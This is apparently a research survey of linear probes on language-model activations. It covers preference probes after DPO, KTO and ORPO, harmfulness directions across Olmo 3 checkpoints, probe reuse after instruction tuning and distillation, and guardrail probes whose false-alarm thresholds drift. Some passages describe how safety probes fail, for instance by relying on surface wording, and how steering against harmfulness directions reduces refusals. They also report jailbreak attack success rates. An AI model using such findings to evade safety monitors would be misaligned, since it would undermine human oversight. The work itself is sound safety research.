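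The extra training was also limited. The researchers used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which learn a small correction to selected matrices while the model's original weights stay frozen. The adapters had rank 16 and applied only to the attention layers, so training could not alter the feed-forward layers. The learning rate for DPO, SimPO and KTO was 5 × 10⁻⁷. Galatolo and Beloucif, in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained adapters of the same rank on the same matrices and, after a search, chose a learning rate 200 times as high. The low rate used here may explain why SimPO changed so little, but KTO used the same rate, so its 16-point rise on SmolLM3 is surprising.

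Sinha and colleagues attribute KTO's success to the extra weight it gives to bad answers, but their settings weighted good and bad answers equally, at 1.0. They attribute the decline in the probe's accuracy under DPO and ORPO to training directly on differences in probability between paired answers. They group SimPO with PPO as methods that improve the model iteratively. But SimPO uses fixed pairs and a variant of DPO's loss, so by their explanation it should have lowered the probe's accuracy too.

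ORPO's lower probe accuracy may simply be a side effect of general damage to the models. Its learning rate was ten times DPO's, and training with it cut Llama's average MT-Bench score from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41. The effect on the probe was surprisingly small, though. On Llama, it still picked the preferred answer 78.6% of the time, so a probe can separate good answers from bad ones using the activations of a model whose own answers have become much worse.

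A more basic problem is that the mirrored dataset can leak training examples into the test set. If Δx is in the training set and −Δx is in the test set, a probe that has memorised the first will automatically get the second right. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, withdrew an earlier result for this reason. A probe with the same mirrored design had scored 84.5%, but it scored 61.5% when Kirin kept both copies of each pair on the same side of the split and corrected a smaller error.

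Sinha and colleagues don't say whether their folds kept mirrored copies together. If they split the rows at random, about 80% of the test rows would have had a mirror image in the training set. Suppose the true accuracy on new pairs is 62%, close to what Galatolo and Beloucif found for the same Llama model on UltraFeedback, and that the probe fits 90% of its training pairs. The reported accuracy would then be

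0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.844,

which is exactly the 84.4% reported for Llama before the extra training. The 90% is an assumption that makes the sum work, so this only shows that leakage could produce a score of that size.

Leakage can't explain the whole difference. Even if the probe classified every leaked row correctly, it would need 79% accuracy on the remaining pairs to reach KTO's 95.8% on Llama. Part of the difference may come from the test pairs, because the researchers drew them from the version of UltraFeedback that matched each algorithm. KTO's version lists answers singly, so someone had to assemble the pairs, and if the two answers in a pair came from different prompts, the probe could use differences between the prompts to tell them apart. The version for PPO and GRPO matches each preferred answer with every rejected one, so the same preferred answer can appear in both training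 and test pairs. But this overlap would affect PPO as much as GRPO, and PPO's scores didn't rise. Running the original instruct model on each algorithm's pairs would show how much of the change comes from the data.

The highest scores also look implausibly high compared with those of full reward models. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026), reward models with 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback identified the preferred answer in about 77% of new pairs. If the highest scores are right, a linear probe on a model half that size beats these reward models by about 20 points. The two studies prepared the dataset differently, and some versions may have easier pairs, but a gap that large needs independent replication before anyone bases a theory of KTO on it.

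Even a reliable probe score would not identify which part of the model preference training changes. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) investigates this by copying activations between a model and its preference-tuned version. Most of the effect came from one middle layer out of 16, for a single pair of models and a small set of data. The best probe layer in Sinha and colleagues' Llama moved from 11 to 24 after KTO, but the training did not necessarily act at layer 24.

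### Coding and mathematics in the MT-Bench scores

MT-Bench scores mathematics and coding separately, but Sinha and colleagues' probes pool all kinds of prompts. The study therefore can't show whether preferred and rejected answers became easier to separate in these two domains than in others.

ORPO damaged Llama's performance across domains. Its mathematics score fell from 8.25 to 2.75, coding from 4.80 to 1.45 and writing from 6.70 to 1.70. On SmolLM3, coding fell by 0.65 to 1.05 points under every algorithm except SimPO, while mathematics changed by less than half a point. Coding fell under both PPO, which left the probe's accuracy unchanged, and KTO, which raised that accuracy most. Each domain has only about ten scored turns, so a few bad programs could account for the drop in SmolLM3's coding score.

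Sorting the UltraFeedback prompts by domain and testing the existing probes on each group would give a direct answer. But the probes would still predict a judge's overall rating, which might be higher for a clear explanation with a wrong final number than for a terse but correct one.

### Answer preferences before and after post-training

Galatolo and Beloucif compared pretrained models with their preference-tuned versions, a comparison missing from Sinha and colleagues' study. They used UltraFeedback, Anthropic's HH-RLHF (in which people chose between two replies) and Nectar (a collection of ranked chatbot answers). The table shows the accuracy of their probes before and after post-training.

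| Model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2% → 57.7% | 62.6% → 62.8% | 77.7% → 79.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5% → 61.0% | 60.2% → 62.3% | 79.0% → 80.4% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 57.7% → 59.4% | 62.1% → 60.0% | 75.3% → 76.3% |

No change exceeds 2.1 points, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements. The dataset matters far more, with scores 17 to 22 points lower on HH-RLHF than on Nectar. Human annotators agree with one another only about 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, so the low scores there may be due more to noisy labels than to the models.

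The base-instruct gap for answer preferences is therefore close to zero in these models, whereas Gilg found a substantial gap for task preferences in Gemma 3 27B. The studies use different models and measures, but pretraining data could plausibly explain the contrast. Much of what makes an answer good is visible in its text, and the data includes a lot of good and bad writing. It contains much less information about which tasks a future assistant will choose.

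Post-training may make some answer preferences harder to read from a model's activations. Galatolo and Beloucif also studied PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. Preferred and rejected answers had clearly different average activations in the pretrained model, but the difference was much smaller or absent in the post-trained version. The evidence comes mostly from plots of the activations, but it suggests that the effect of post-training depends on whether the probe's target matches the preferences used in training.

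A model can also encode this information without using it in its own judgements. The post-trained Qwen 3 0.6B did no better than chance when it judged the pairs itself, although probes on its activations scored between 59% and 76%. Galatolo and Beloucif trained probes on 500 labelled pairs, used them to label up to 50,000 more, and ran DPO on the result. On HH-RLHF, this beat DPO on the 500 original labels for four of five models. DPO on original labels needed somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 pairs to match it.

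Kirin's results on HH-RLHF are similar, although they come from Ouro-2.6B, a looped transformer that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. On the model's reasoning version, the corrected linear probe scored 61.5%, compared with 51.8% for always picking the longer reply. An earlier protocol, which cut off the end of some conversations, gave 55.5% for the base model, 56.5% for the reasoning version and 57.0% for a version with further reinforcement learning. Only the 1.5-point difference between the base model and the reinforcement-learning version was statistically clear. Kirin gives no corrected figure for the base model, but the cut-off affected all three versions, so it is unlikely to have obscured a large gap between them.

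Le and colleagues tested whether answer-preference probes work on unfamiliar data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama as a reward model on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, using labels from a weaker model. They then froze the Llama, fitted a linear probe to the original HelpSteer3 labels and applied it unchanged to two other datasets. The probe scored 71% on new HelpSteer3 pairs and 69% on UltraFeedback, but only 55% on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

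When Le and colleagues added a training penalty for moving the activations away from those of the original Llama, the three scores rose to 75%, 70% and 60%. Ordinary training had apparently made some preference information harder to read from the activations, even on the dataset that supplied the training pairs. They did not fit the same probe to the original Llama, so it is unclear whether the penalty preserved existing information or helped training add more.

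## Olmo 3 7B: harmfulness directions from pretraining to the final model

Researchers can use Olmo 3's public checkpoints to check whether post-training changes a direction more than the long pretraining before it, and which stage changes it most. In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi followed harmfulness directions through 39 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model, from random weights to the released instruct model. They posted the work on the forum LessWrong in June 2026 and call it an exploratory report.

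### Seven kinds of harm at 39 checkpoints

Of the 39 checkpoints, 28 come from the main stage of pretraining, spaced 1,000 steps apart at first, then 10,000, then 100,000. Five come from midtraining, and two come from a stage that trains the model to handle longer text. The last four are the finished base model and the models after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

At each checkpoint, Pace and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction for seven categories of harm: discrimination, drugs, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violations and violence. The harmful prompts came from BeaverTails, a dataset sorted by type of harm, and the harmless ones from Alpaca. Each category had 1,000 prompts for computing the direction and about 150 for testing it. They also computed an eighth direction, for general harm, by pooling equal numbers of prompts from the seven categories.

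The researchers read the residual stream at layer 15 in every checkpoint because the general direction had the highest AUC there in the last one, the instruct model. Using the same layer makes the directions comparable, but layer 15 may not suit the earlier checkpoints.

### High scores from a random network

The AUC was already above 0.9 near initialisation, when the weights were still almost random. It stayed close to its maximum through the rest of training, and the curves for the seven categories were nearly identical.

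A random network hasn't learned to represent harmfulness, but it gives each token its own vector and mixes the vectors of earlier tokens into later positions. The activations at layer 15 therefore carry information about the words in the prompt. If one dataset often mentions stealing and the other often contains requests for summaries, a difference of means will separate them.

The direction depends on the true labels. When the researchers assigned labels at random, the AUC averaged 0.51 over 20 attempts. Single attempts varied widely at late checkpoints because a small accidental imbalance in the labels could correlate with a real difference between prompts, so running this check only once could give a misleading answer.

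To remove the shared vocabulary, Pace and colleagues had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different words while keeping their meaning. In some categories, the AUC at early checkpoints fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy it stayed near 1 even at initialisation, so the rewritten prompts must still have contained some cue that can be detected without understanding the text. The scores then changed unevenly during pretraining, with sharp jumps around steps 80,000 and 200,000, and were high after SFT.

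### Cleaned and paraphrased prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a similar problem in seven fully trained instruct models. They trained classifiers on the last layer's activations at the last token of each prompt, and these were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. But naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100% on the same kind of test, mostly above 95%.

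They then had GPT-4o make a "cleaned" copy of each harmful prompt, which keeps the sentence structure but replaces the harmful content. For example, a request to make a bomb becomes a request to make bread. Another copy paraphrases the cleaned prompt to change its structure. A harm classifier should label both copies harmless. The table gives the accuracy for HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, with Alpaca as the harmless training set.

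| Model | Original, harmful | Cleaned, harmless | Paraphrased, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The classifiers labeled most of the cleaned prompts harmful and nearly all of the paraphrased ones harmless, so they relied heavily on sentence structure. Alarming words also caused false positives on 40 to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

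The models' own answers were more accurate. When Wang and colleagues asked the three models in the table whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each dataset.

Performance also collapsed on harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets, but the threshold may explain some of this. One classifier for Gemma 3 27B missed every harmful request in HarmBench, though it might still have scored those requests above ordinary instructions. The Olmo study's test is easier to pass because AUC measures only that ranking.

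The same experiments compared base and instruct models, and classifiers for both scored above 99% on familiar data. On AdvBench, an unfamiliar set of harmful requests, the base and instruct versions scored 33% and 34% for Gemma 3 4B, 47% and 42% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 46% and 43% for Qwen 2.5 14B. Only Gemma's instruct version beat its base version, although Wang and colleagues describe the instruct models as marginally better on unfamiliar data. These results don't show the large base-instruct gap that Gilg found on harmful requests. However, Gilg's probe had to predict which harmful requests the model avoided most, which is harder than telling harmful requests from harmless ones. These two tests could also easily miss a gap, because scores on familiar data are near the maximum and scores on AdvBench depend on the classification threshold.

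Pace and colleagues tested the Olmo directions on the same cleaned and paraphrased prompts and on another harmful dataset, MaliciousInstruct. In each case the direction still came from BeaverTails and Alpaca.

| Harmful test prompts | Harmless test prompts | AUC early in pretraining | Course over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Alpaca | Above 0.9 | Stays near the ceiling |
| BeaverTails, reworded | Alpaca, reworded | About 0.6 to 0.8 in some categories | Uneven |
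| MaliciousInstruct | Several other datasets | High at some checkpoints | Uneven |
| AdvBench or HarmBench | Cleaned copies | Near chance at initialisation | Close to a steady rise |
| AdvBench or HarmBench | Paraphrased copies | High at some checkpoints | Uneven |

Only the cleaned copies gave the pattern expected of a model that gradually learns what is harmful. A harmful prompt and its cleaned copy share the same structure and most of the same words, so a random network has very little basis for separating them. Paraphrased harmless prompts have a different structure from the harmful ones, so a direction that responds to structure can separate the two. This may also be why the classifiers in the earlier table did so well on paraphrased prompts.

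Even the cleaned copies differ from the originals in a few words, so the AUC might have risen because the model was learning which words are dangerous rather than learning to understand requests.

### The turn at supervised fine-tuning

The researchers tracked how the harmfulness directions changed by computing the cosine similarity between the directions at every pair of checkpoints. Similarity declined gradually within three periods (early and middle pretraining, late pretraining up to the base model, and post-training) and steeply between them. In every category, the largest single rotation was between the base model and the SFT model. DPO and reinforcement learning then changed the direction little. The length of each direction, which is the distance between the harmful and harmless means, had mostly settled early in pretraining, so later changes were mainly in angle.

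Uneven spacing can make a gradual change look abrupt, because directions have more time to diverge between distant checkpoints. Pace and colleagues point out that spacing can't fully explain the boundary within pretraining, because the checkpoints around it are evenly spaced. They could not rule out spacing as the explanation for the turn at SFT, because they didn't know how much training separated the two models.

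*Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which documents a related model, reports that Olmo 3's Think SFT used 45.4 billion tokens. If the study used the Instruct series throughout, the gap also covers the Instruct SFT that follows. This second round is much shorter. Olmo Hybrid's own version, which has almost the same number of examples, used 3.4 billion tokens.

The direction turned further during SFT than over much longer stretches of pretraining. SFT used about 49 billion tokens, which is a lot for fine-tuning but far fewer than the trillions used in pretraining, where checkpoints 100,000 steps apart are separated by hundreds of billions of tokens.

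Token counts don't show whether the harmfulness direction turned suddenly or which training round caused the turn. Testing the Think SFT model separately would identify the round. The prompt format also needs checking, because if the post-trained models received the prompts inside chat markers and the base model received them as plain text, the markers would cause some of the turn.

A harmfulness direction from an earlier checkpoint can still work after the model's direction has rotated a lot. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards still separated harmful from harmless prompts at later checkpoints, including those after post-training, and the post-training directions worked on checkpoints back to about the same step. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but did much worse after SFT. However, all these tests used the original BeaverTails and Alpaca prompts,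 so the transfer may partly reflect sensitivity to surface cues.

### Privacy stays apart from other harms

The seven directions remained related but distinct. Those for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs formed a fairly tight group near general harm. Discrimination and hate speech were further away, and privacy was the clearest outlier. During SFT, privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to general harm.

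Some of the similarity comes from the method. Every direction starts from essentially the same harmless mean, which gives them a common component even if the harms have nothing to do with one another. If the seven harmful means and the harmless mean were all equally far apart, any two directions would have a cosine of 0.5. The direction for general harm is roughly the average of the seven. For seven directions of equal length with a cosine of c between each pair, the cosine between any one of them and their average is

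√((1 + 6c) / 7),

which is 0.76 when c = 0.5. A category can therefore look close to "general harm" in a model that has no general concept of harm.

Differences between the categories are more informative, but the wording of the prompts probably explains some of them. Part of the arrangement was visible at initialisation, and each category's relation to general harm was largely set within the first few thousand steps. Privacy was one of the two categories that a random network could recognise even after rewording, so its prompts may have an unusual form, perhaps because they often ask for a particular person's details. The movement of privacy and hate speech during SFT is better evidence about the model, because the prompts were the same before and after.

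In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about the geometry of harm. They trained linear probes for 55 subcategories of harm, from racial hate to employment scams, on the attention outputs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which are among the vectors that each layer adds to the residual stream. They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that best summarise a set of vectors, to the probes' weights. A single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total at all but one layer.

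For n directions of equal length with a cosine of c between each pair, the leading direction's share is

(1 + (n − 1)c) / n.

With 55 directions, a share of 95% requires a cosine of about 0.95, so the probes pointed in nearly the same direction. A cosine of 0.5 would give a share of only 51%.

The training data may explain this. The researchers trained each probe on ten prompts from one subcategory and ten from Alpaca. With so few examples, a probe can succeed by detecting any difference between the harmful dataset and Alpaca, and those differences would be much the same for all 55 subcategories. The transfer results fit this explanation, since average accuracy was 90% on held-out prompts but 65% on HarmBench and a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers grouped the probes by their weights, the groups were unrelated to the dataset's broader categories of harm.

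Other directions worked nearly as well as the first. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes, average accuracy fell only from 90% to 87%. The low rank they found describes their probes better than it describes the model, and it doesn't contradict the more varied results in Olmo.

### Harm, or the whole space?

All seven directions turned at the same points in training, and the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts moved at those points too. Pace and colleagues conclude that training mostly reshapes the whole activation space, and the harmfulness directions move with it.

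The shared timing is weaker evidence than it appears, again because the directions share a harmless mean. If SFT had moved only the activations for Alpaca's prompts, all seven directions would have turned together. This is plausible, since SFT trains the model to answer everyday instructions like Alpaca's. A shift that moved every prompt's activations by the same vector would not turn any of the directions, because it cancels in the difference of means.

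A general change in the space can also raise a probe's score without any new information about harm. During pretraining, activations became much more tightly grouped around their class means, and harmful and harmless prompts did so almost identically. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the class means are a distance m apart, then

AUC = Φ( m / (σ√2) ).

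When m equals σ, the AUC is 0.76. Halving σ while m stays the same raises it to 0.92. Shrinking the whole space by half would halve both m and σ and leave the AUC unchanged, so tightening the groups raises the AUC only if their spread shrinks by a larger proportion than the distance between them.

Deciding between the two accounts requires a direction unrelated to harm. The researchers computed one for truthfulness, from a dataset about cities, but used it only to compare AUC. Its AUC did not start near the ceiling, which suggests that the high early scores for harm depend on the datasets. It would be more useful to know how far the truthfulness direction turned at SFT. In Tsatsos's comparison of other models, control directions turned as much as the safety direction, which favours a general change.

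One could also estimate a single rotation between the base and SFT models from neutral text, then apply it to the base model's harmfulness direction. If the result matched the SFT model's harmfulness direction, a general rotation would be enough to explain the change in direction. Any remaining angle might reflect a change specific to harm.

### Steering the final model with older directions

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Pace and colleagues took them from six checkpoints and added them to the activations of the final instruct model, at strengths from −2 to 2. Positive strengths push towards harmfulness. Half of the test questions were harmful and half were harmless, and a judge model marked each answer as a refusal, compliance or incoherent text. Without steering, the model refused about 31% of the questions.

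Steering with directions from the start of pretraining tended to make the model incoherent, and rescaling them to suit the size of the model's activations did not give reliable control over refusal. With directions from about step 100,000 onward, small amounts of steering changed the refusal rate modestly in the expected way. Directions from post-training checkpoints had much stronger effects, and even a small positive amount of steering could greatly increase refusals.

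The researchers suggest that alignment training makes the model more sensitive to these directions. Their experiment can't show this, because they always steered the same model and varied only the direction. A simpler explanation is that directions from late checkpoints are closer to the final model's own direction. If a direction from the base model has a cosine of 0.5 with the final model's, adding it pushes the activations only half as far along the final model's direction, and the rest of the push is in other directions. Measuring sensitivity would require steering several checkpoints, each with its own direction, and using an outcome other than refusal for the base model, which has had little training in refusing.

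Large positive steering sometimes made the model refuse almost every request, while negative steering reduced refusals only modestly. The starting refusal rate explains some of this asymmetry, since a rate of 31% can rise by 69 points but fall by only 31. The researchers suggest that perceived harmfulness is one of several things that lead the model to refuse, so reducing it doesn't stop the model from refusing.

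Shah and colleagues steered Llama along their dominant direction and tested whether its answers were safe. Steering cut the success rate of an automated attack, which searches for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, from 94% to 50%. On Qwen2 7B the rate was 100% with or without steering. They subtract the harmfulness direction to make answers safer, whereas subtracting it in Olmo made refusals rarer. The two results may not conflict, because singular value decomposition leaves the sign of a direction arbitrary, so subtracting their direction could amount to adding harmfulness.

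*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* argues that models represent the two separately, which makes refusal an imperfect measure of a harmfulness direction. During DPO, for example, Olmo 3 7B became less likely to refuse, but its harmfulness directions barely rotated. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* attributes most of the change in the model's values during this stage, including the fall in safety-related values, to the lower tendency to refuse.

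## Four model families: reusing a harmful-request probe after instruction tuning and distillation

Harmfulness directions from fairly early Olmo 3 checkpoints still worked on much later ones, but the wording of the test prompts largely revealed which requests were harmful. Tsatsos ran a similar test on four other base models, using prompts designed to prevent this. For each base model, Tsatsos trained a probe for harmful requests, then applied it unchanged to the developer's instruct version and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into the same base.

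### Harmful requests in base models

A base model's probe is worth reusing only if the base model already separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) found this separation in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*. They trained simple classifiers on the last token's activation at every layer of models from five families, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy was close to chance before the first layer, near 80% after it and above 95% a few layers later. Base models did about as well as chat models, so the researchers concluded that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining.

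The test was easy because the two sets of questions differed in style as well as content. The harmful questions came from public benchmarks, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones. The classifiers scored at chance before the first layer, where the last token's vector contains no information about the rest of the prompt. Zhou and colleagues take this score as evidence that the classifiers were not simply overfitting, but a detector of alarming words would also improve once the first layer mixed in information from the other words. Wang and colleagues later found that classifiers of this kind rely heavily on surface cues.

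Zhou and colleagues applied each model's final output step to its middle layers. In chat models, this produced words with a negative tone for harmful requests and a positive tone for normal ones. Base models showed no such pattern. This fits the idea that post-training connects a distinction the model already makes to how it replies.

### Prompts that share their alarming words

Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that other researchers wrote to test whether chatbots refuse harmless requests. The safe prompts come in ten types, such as figurative language, historical events and the privacy of fictional characters. Each type has unsafe counterparts that use the same alarming words. For example, a question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. Two pairs of types each share a set of counterparts, so the prompts form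 eight groups.

Each round of testing holds out one of eight groups and trains the probe on the other seven, so its training data doesn't include the kind of contrast it is tested on. Tsatsos chose the layer using only the training groups. This involved fitting a difference-of-means direction on six of them at every layer and scoring it on the seventh, with each group taking a turn as the seventh. The best layer varied between rounds. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it ranged from 12 to 23. Fixing one layer per family gave similar results, though the largest loss in AUC grew from 0.011 to 0.019.

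All the models in a family received the same raw text without chat markers, and the probes read activations averaged over the last eight tokens. This avoids the token mismatch in Gilg's experiment on Gemma, but it also means that the instruct models ran outside their usual chat format.

The second test used prompts from OR-Bench, another benchmark for unnecessary refusals. It has 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but were labelled safe by the benchmark's moderation process, and 655 that were labelled toxic. For this test, the probes were trained on all 450 XSTest prompts and no OR-Bench prompts.

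### Large turns and small changes in AUC

A model's safety direction is the difference of means between unsafe and safe prompts. In the table, "turn" is the angle between the safety directions of the base model and its successor. "Change" is the old probe's AUC on the successor minus its AUC on the base model. A "new probe" is trained on the successor.

| Base model | Successor | Turn | XSTest: base | Change | New probe | OR-Bench: base | Change | New probe |
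|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | −0.003 | 0.881 | 0.747 | −0.010 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruct | 33.6° | 0.878 | −0.006 | 0.899 | 0.747 | +0.016 | 0.735 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | −0.011 | 0.930 | 0.669 | +0.042 | 0.713 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruct | 24.2° | 0.908 | +0.017 | 0.948 | 0.669 | +0.024 | 0.752 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | +0.003 | 0.923 | 0.702 | +0.011 | 0.724 |
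| Qwen2.5 14B | Instruct | 17.4° | 0.899 | +0.027 | 0.951 | 0.702 | +0.053 | 0.815 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | +0.010 | 0.958 | 0.840 | −0.015 | 0.847 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Instruct | 17.1° | 0.931 | +0.006 | 0.948 | 0.840 | +0.011 | 0.871 |

The safety direction rotated by 17° to 35°, but the old probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. Larger rotations did not reliably lead to larger drops in AUC.

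The XSTest results alone can't rule out a moderate loss. For the distilled mathematics model, the 95% interval includes losses of up to 0.045, and the true uncertainty is greater because any two rounds share six of their seven training groups. The agreement across four families and two test sets is stronger evidence against a moderate loss. The OR-Bench intervals are narrower, and the only loss they clearly distinguish from zero is 0.015, for the distilled Qwen2.5 32B.

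The new probes measure the base-instruct gap for harmfulness, which was small on XSTest, between 0.016 and 0.052. On OR-Bench it ranged from −0.012 for the mathematics model to 0.113 for Qwen2.5 14B. In three of the four families, instruction tuning therefore improved a probe's performance more on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones, as with Gemma's task preferences. The old probe captured only some of this improvement. On the instruct version of Qwen2.5 14B, it gained 0.053, less than half of the new probe's 0.113.

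### From an angle to an AUC

A turn of 35° sounds as though it should do more damage. To see why it doesn't, suppose, as in the Olmo calculation, that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and let d′ be the distance between their means in standard deviations. The difference between two random scores has √2 times the spread of a single score, so

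AUC = Φ(d′/√2), and therefore d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC).

Now suppose that the two groups of activations are round clouds, with the same spread in every direction. A probe that points straight from one mean to the other sees the full separation d′. A probe at an angle θ to that line sees the distance between the means shrink by a factor of cos θ, while the spread stays the same. It keeps a share cos θ of d′, and its AUC is

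AUC(θ) = Φ(cos θ · Φ⁻¹(AUC(0))).

For the distilled Llama, the new probe's AUC is 0.930, which gives d′ = √2 × 1.476 = 2.09. The cosine of 35.1° is 0.818, so the old probe should have a d′ of 0.818 × 2.09 = 1.71, or an AUC of about 0.89. The measured AUC was 0.897.

The loss stays small because the cosine falls slowly at first and because AUC responds weakly to changes in separation when it is already high. Starting from an AUC of 0.930, a turn of 17° would lower it to 0.921, a turn of 35° to 0.887, and a turn of 60° to 0.770. The probe would be no better than chance only at 90°.

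The formula compares the old probe with a new one, so it can show a loss even when the old probe works as well as it did on the base model. For example, a probe with weights (1, 0) reads only the first coordinate. If the class means are 4 units apart along that coordinate and post-training moves every harmful prompt by (0, 2.8), the difference of means turns by 35°. The old probe's scores stay the same, as in the six-point example, because the movement is at right angles to its weights. But a new probe could use a separation of √(4² + 2.8²), or about 4.88, so the old probe's separation of 4 is now 82% of what is available, which matches the cosine of 35°.

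In all four distilled models, the old probe kept 88% to 98% of the new probe's separation, more than the 82% to 86% the formula predicts. Real clouds are not round, and if prompts of the same class vary widely along the second coordinate, extra distance between the means in that direction adds less to a new probe's separation, so the old probe's share rises above the cosine. The effect may not be general, since the instruct models were above the prediction in two families and below it in the other two. Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory.

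The weights of the old and new probes differed even more than the safety directions did, with cosines of 0.67 to 0.77 in the distilled models (angles of about 48° to 40°). These angles are weak evidence that the model changed, because two probes fitted to the same model can also point in different directions, and Tsatsos did not measure how far apart such probes usually are.

### Thirty-eight control directions

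The safety direction might have turned because post-training changes how models handle harmful requests, or because it changes their representations in general. To test this, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from the same prompts, using labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five of them come from the 35 ways to divide eight groups of prompts into two sets of four, with each direction running from one set to the other. The other three use labels for whether the first word is "How", whether any later word begins with a capital letter, and whether the prompt is longer than the median.

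Under distillation, these directions turned about as far as the safety direction did. The safety direction turned slightly more than the directions from all 35 divisions in three families and slightly less in the mathematics model, with cosines differing by only about 0.01. The direction for prompt length turned further than the safety direction in every family. Sampling error in the means doesn't explain the angles, because correcting for it changed the cosines by at most 0.03.

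A rotation of 30° to 35° is therefore ordinary for these distilled models. But the controls cover only distillation, and instruction tuning is more likely to affect the safety direction specifically because it includes training on how to respond to harmful requests.

The controls also can't show whether directions for some domains turn more than those for others, since every prompt comes from XSTest. One of the four base models is a mathematics model, yet neither XSTest nor OR-Bench tests mathematics. Its safety direction turned 34° under instruction tuning, compared with 17° in the two general Qwen models. The larger turn may be because its specialised training had moved it further from ordinary chat. Researchers could use the same method to compare domains directly, by building a direction that separates correct from incorrect mathematics solutions in each model and comparing how far it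 and the safety direction turn.

### False alarms on prompts that sound harmful

Tsatsos trained text-only baselines on the same XSTest prompts to see how much the probes gained from the models. The best baseline, which counts sequences of three to five characters, reached an AUC of 0.728. The four base models' probes beat it in every round of testing, by an average of 0.15 to 0.20.

On OR-Bench, the probes' margin over the text-only baseline shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The baseline's AUC was 0.640, and the probes' ranged from 0.669 in Llama to 0.840 in Qwen2.5 32B, so the probe added almost nothing for Llama. The baseline was also weak. A regression on a strong text embedding, like the one Gilg later used for preferences, might have closed more of the gap.

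At the default threshold, a predicted probability of 0.5 for "unsafe", the base probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that only sound harmful, and at most 3% of everyday Alpaca instructions. The probes therefore partly detect alarming language, even though both classes in the training data contained alarming words. Separating toxic prompts from Alpaca instructions, with AUCs of at least 0.944, was much easier than separating them from the harmful-sounding benign prompts, so testing against ordinary harmless prompts can overstate how well a probe works.

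Thresholds did not carry over between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, which scored lower overall. Thresholds also did not carry over well between models. On the distilled models, the unchanged probes flagged 38% to 68% of the benign but alarming prompts, up from a range of 29% to 42%.

### A stable ranking with a moving threshold

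AUC can fail to show this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. Shire and Kim (2026) measured the problem directly in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts on the base model, then applied the same probe and threshold to the instruct model. The table shows the results for six families on Aegis 2.0, a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts.

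| Base model | Benign prompts flagged, relative to base | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 17.4 times | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.8 times | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 3.1 times | 38% → 57% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.4 times | 42% → 54% | 0.916 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 times | 41% → 54% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6 times | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |

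Every instruct model had more false alarms, though the AUC never changed by more than 0.006. Mistral's false-alarm rate rose from about 1% to 15%, and a uniform shift in scores is enough to produce a rise of that size. If benign scores are normally distributed, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations leaves the threshold 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, so about 15% of benign prompts exceed it.

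The spread of the scores changed as well as the mean. Among the layers where the false-alarm rate changed most, estimates based on the new mean and spread were within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 86% of cases, compared with 27% for estimates based on the new mean alone.

Shire and Kim restored the probe's false-alarm rate to its target without any new labels. They ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold at the score that 1% of the prompts exceeded.

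### Safety data and safety probes

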